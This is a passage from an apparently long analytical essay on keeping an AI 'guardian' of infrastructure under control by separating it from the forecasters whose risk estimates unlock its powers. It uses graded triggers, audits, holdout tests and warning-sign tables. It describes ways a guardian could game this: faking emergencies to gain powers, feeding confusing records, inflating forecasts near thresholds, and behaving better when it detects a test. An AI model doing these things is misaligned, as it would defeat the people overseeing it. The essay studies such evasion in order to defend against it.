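Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure here, because a forecaster that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time, compared with 95% for this one. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) shows that several standard measures favour thresholds near zero or one as events become rarer. The measures it proposes instead kept thresholds stable in simulations of events as rare as one in a million.

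How many false alarms people should accept depends on what they do when they get an alarm. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues describe a British trial in which flooding followed 9 of 36 advisory warnings. Emergency responders had said that if fewer than 70% of alarms were correct, they could do little more than raise awareness. Acting on an alarm can also be sensible even if the alarm turns out to be false. The Netherlands evacuated about 200,000 people in 1995 and the dykes held, but that doesn't show that people should have stayed.

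### Graded permissions

The 10% trigger for disconnecting the grid assumes that the guardian has no cheaper option. The table adds two, again for an attack that would cost $10 billion.

| Action | Cost | Loss averted | Trigger if it's the only option | Trigger if the cheaper actions are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the operators | $5 million | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Block remote access to the most exposed stations | $60 million | 30% | 2% | 2.8% |
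| Disconnect all control systems | $750 million | 75% | 10% | 15.3% |

The last column compares each action with the one above it. Disconnecting everything costs $690 million more than blocking remote access and averts another 45% of the loss, so it's worth the extra money only when the forecast probability is above 15.3%. At 12%, blocking remote access is the better choice.

Graded permissions also make small exaggerations less rewarding. With a single threshold at 10%, a forecaster that reports 10% instead of 9% gives the guardian all its powers. With several steps, an exaggeration of that size usually unlocks nothing, and at most it unlocks one step.

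Asteroid monitoring already uses graded triggers and separates forecasting from planning. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) plans space missions in response. Under SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), IAWN warns the world when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Mission planning starts at the same probability, for objects larger than 50 metres that might hit within 50 years. Emergency planning on the ground starts at 10%, for objects larger than 20 metres that might hit within 20 years.

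In January 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1%. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) reports that the chance peaked at 3.1% in February and fell to 0.004% within a week. Passing 1% had triggered only warnings, planning and closer observation, so people lost little when the danger faded. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) says that this rise and fall followed an expected pattern. If a 3.1% forecast is correct, about 97% of such warnings will not be followed by an impact.

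The episode also shows how a threshold can lead separate forecasters to coordinate. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) reports that three centres compared their calculations a few days before the warning. They accepted minor differences but agreed that 1% "should be crossed at the same time", and all three crossed it on 27 January. Comparing results helped them find the sources of their differences, but people who saw all three cross 1% together could overestimate how independent they were. A guardian's forecasters should submit sealed estimates before they compare results. Their job would also be harder because, unlike an asteroid, the threats they forecast could react to the forecasts.

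### Disagreement and missing forecasts

If the median forecast is 2% but one forecaster reports 12%, the board could immediately permit minor, reversible actions and give that forecaster a deadline to show its evidence. Drastic action would still require a high median.

A forecaster may also give no forecast, as Bengio's predictor should when it is very uncertain. The guardian gains by supplying confusing records if the rules treat a missing forecast as a high one, while an attacker gains by causing confusion if they treat it as zero. The board could instead keep the last valid estimate for a few days, allow only reversible actions, and call in a human panel.

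Without rules agreed in advance, people may fail to act even on good warnings. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues write that forecasters gave 11 months of early warning before the 2011 famine in Somalia. During several months of urgent warnings, donors provided only 47% of the money aid agencies had requested. Within two months of the declaration of famine, funding exceeded the original request. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues propose settling the action, the money and the person responsible before the forecast arrives.

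### Emergencies that leave no time to consult

Some attacks may unfold too fast for any outside forecast. Letting the guardian act alone when waiting would be catastrophic would address this, but the guardian would then judge both the danger and the urgency itself. If the forecaster would rate an intrusion at 2%, the guardian could wait and receive 2 units, or take 12 by claiming that the attack will succeed within ten minutes. If no attack follows, it can say that it prevented one.

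The board can narrow this loophole in several ways:

- Keep an AI forecaster on permanent standby, so that the exception covers only threats that develop within seconds.
- Define an emergency by readings from sensors that the guardian doesn't control, such as an intruder commanding three power stations.
- Allow only listed, reversible actions, which lapse after an hour unless the forecaster confirms the danger.
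- Limit all emergency actions together to a fixed allowance, such as 5 units a year.

The allowance caps the damage from false emergencies, but an attacker could stage minor ones to use it up before a major attack.

After each emergency, the forecaster should judge the records as they stood before the guardian acted, without being told whether it acted. If the forecaster keeps estimating about 2% for incidents that the guardian rated at 12%, the board should withdraw the exception.

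### Outside estimates that trigger AI safeguards

Existing triggers for AI work in the opposite direction, restricting a model when it looks dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers' "if-then commitments", such as adding security, monitoring and limits on deployment if they find that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons. The developer therefore gains from a low estimate, as the factories in Gujarat did.

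Outsiders may have little say in these decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the company consults external experts "as needed" once a model reaches an alert threshold. The resulting analysis only informs the company's response. The review scored this framework 10% for having third parties vet its safeguards and 0% for having them replicate its tests.

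The European Union comes closer to having a separate forecaster. Its AI Act created a panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026. Members must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They can vote by simple majority to issue a "qualified alert" that a model poses a risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and request safety measures.

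An alert is the result of a panel vote, not a probability estimate, and the Commission decides how to respond. The panel also depends on the Commission's AI Office for evidence, because the office can refuse its requests for company documents. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission, November 2026) says that the panel had contributed questions to the office's inquiries into loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but doesn't mention an alert. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter complaining that the law's most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

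### How many forecasts an audit needs

Auditors can expose a large exaggeration fairly quickly. If a forecaster gives 50 separate threats a 12% chance each, about six should happen. If the forecasts are right, the chance that at most one happens is

0.88⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.12 × 0.88⁴⁹ = 1.3%.

If the true danger is 2%, the chance of seeing one event or none is 74%. Such a record is therefore 56 times as likely from this exaggerating forecaster as from an honest one.

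Small exaggerations are much harder to detect. To tell whether forecasts of 3% should have been 2%, auditors need about 1,600 of them. They would expect 48 events if the forecasts were right and 32 if the true rate were 2%. If they object whenever they see 36 or fewer, they will wrongly accuse an honest forecaster slightly less than 5% of the time and catch an exaggerating one about 80% of the time. These figures assume that the threats are independent, and fifty forecasts about the same group of hackers might provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

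Auditors should plan around the number of events they expect, because a long test can still contain very few. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) projected 20 to 34 spikes in its final test period, which contained five. The models still told risky periods from safe ones about as well as before, but their probabilities no longer matched how often spikes happened.

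Checking forecasts too early also distorts the results. If 1,000 threats each have a 2% chance of happening within a year, about ten will have happened after six months, and the other 990 forecasts will still be open. An auditor who looked only at settled forecasts would see that every threat came true and conclude that the forecasts were far too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) finds this distortion in forecasting data. A guardian's auditors should wait until every forecast in a batch has passed its deadline, because even inflated forecasts can look too low before then.

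Rare events need a separate score too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about rare events and 50 about events as uncertain as a coin toss. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. One that has no special knowledge of the rare events but does somewhat better on the coin tosses gets about 0.1. A board that looked only at the total score would choose the second forecaster, even though it is worse at predicting rare events.

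### When prevention hides the danger

All these audits become much weaker when the guardian prevents attacks. Suppose it acts on all fifty of the 12% forecasts and averts three quarters of the attacks. If the forecasts were honest, the danger in each case falls to 3%, and there is a 56% chance that at most one attack succeeds. If the true danger was only 2%, it falls to 0.5%, and that chance is 97%. A record of at most one successful attack, which was 56 times as likely from an exaggerator when the guardian didn't act, is now less than twice as likely. If the guardian averted every attack, the record would be the same whether or not the forecasts were exaggerated.

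Hospitals have a similar problem with programs that predict which patients will need intensive care. Doctors treat the patients that the program rates as high-risk, and many recover. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that a new version trained on these patients' outcomes predicts what happens after doctors have responded to the old version's ratings. Retraining the grid's forecaster in this way would restart the cycle in which its reports swing between 12% and 3%.

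Economists' standard test for biased forecasts also fails. They plot outcomes against forecasts and fit a straight line, which should have a slope of one if the forecasts are good. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu prove that when a policymaker's reactions are uncertain, a forecaster that aims only for accuracy can produce a line that is nearly flat or slopes downwards. The slope for the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts was close to one in the late 1980s, below zero by the mid-2000s, and close to zero by 2016.

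### Ways to recover the evidence

**Withholding action at random** is the most direct remedy. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting aside some patients whose treatment doesn't depend on the risk score. A larger group makes the next version of the score more accurate but leaves more people without its benefits, and the paper shows how to find the best size. A guardian could do the same with minor computer intrusions. If each intrusion has a 12% chance of success, each success costs $100,000, and the guardian would prevent three quarters of the successes, then leaving fifty intrusions alone adds about $450,000 in expected losses. Withholding action in this way makes the original audit possible again, provided that nobody else acts on the forecasts.

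Withholding action also loses relatively little when a forecast is close to the trigger, because the expected benefit of acting is then about equal to the expected harm. But people would withhold action only for minor threats, so a forecaster could give honest forecasts for those, which auditors can check, and exaggerate the threats that bring the guardian real power.

Auditors may be able to check some of a guardian's forecasts without withholding action. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) uses ordinary medical records to judge predictions of what would happen under a different treatment, with liver transplants as an example. This method needs similar patients who received different treatments. If a guardian acted on every case above a strict threshold and none below it, its auditors would have few such comparisons.

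**Precursors** are events that usually come before an attack and that people can observe before the guardian acts. Suppose the forecaster says there is a 60% chance that inspectors will find stolen passwords at each threatened power station. If they find them at 6 or fewer of 20 stations, the forecasts are very probably too high, since accurate forecasts would lead to so few finds less than 1% of the time. Twenty inspections can therefore be as informative as fifty attacks that nobody tries to stop. But inspections don't show how often stolen passwords lead to a blackout.

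**Near misses** include attacks that the guardian stops. After it raids a suspected weapons laboratory, inspectors can find out whether there were any weapons, even though no attack will happen. They should enter before the guardian can plant or destroy evidence. As with markets in near misses, someone still has to estimate how many such laboratories would have caused a catastrophe.

**Questions with known answers** let auditors measure errors directly. Lee and colleagues' simulated worlds are especially useful because researchers can run the same world with and without an intervention. In an epidemic simulator, Lee's team asked models how many people would catch a disease if part of the population were vaccinated. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But when the questions involved no vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard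 set of epidemic equations.

Success in a simulation may not carry over to real catastrophes, and a capable forecaster might recognise the test and behave better than usual. But at least one weakness did carry over. In a strategy game, long-horizon outcomes exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 56% of the time, when the rate should have been at most 25%. Forecasts of historical US measles cases showed the same failure. Models that overstate the chance of rare events can therefore understate how large a growing problem will become, so auditors should check probability and severity separately.

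### Signs that the separation is failing

Some warning signs remain visible even when prevention succeeds, because they appear in the forecasts or in how the guardian uses its powers. Each could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Estimates rise when the guardian's budget is under review | A real rise in danger prompted the review |
| Forecasts bunch just above a trigger | Several similar threats arrived together |
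| Separate forecasters converge shortly before a decision | They all received the same new evidence |
| Estimates rise after the guardian comments on them | The guardian pointed out a real mistake |
| Emergency actions become more common | Attacks have become faster |
| Forecasts are accurate for minor threats but too high for major ones | Major threats are harder to judge |

The bunching test has already worked on people. It helped to expose the Gujarat auditors, whose readings clustered just below the legal limit.

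If the forecaster is an AI, the board can test directly whether a budget review affects its estimates by giving two copies the same evidence and telling only one that the guardian's budget is under review. If the gap between the copies' estimates typically varies by 3 percentage points from case to case, about 56 pairs are enough to detect an average rise of one point, with the same error rates as the audit of 1,600 outcomes. The test misses mistakes that both copies share, and it fails if the copies detect that the review is fictitious.

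The board can't copy a human panel, but it can choose the dates of budget reviews by lottery. A real rise in danger would then be no more likely in a review month than in any other, and estimates that kept rising at review time would be hard to explain innocently.
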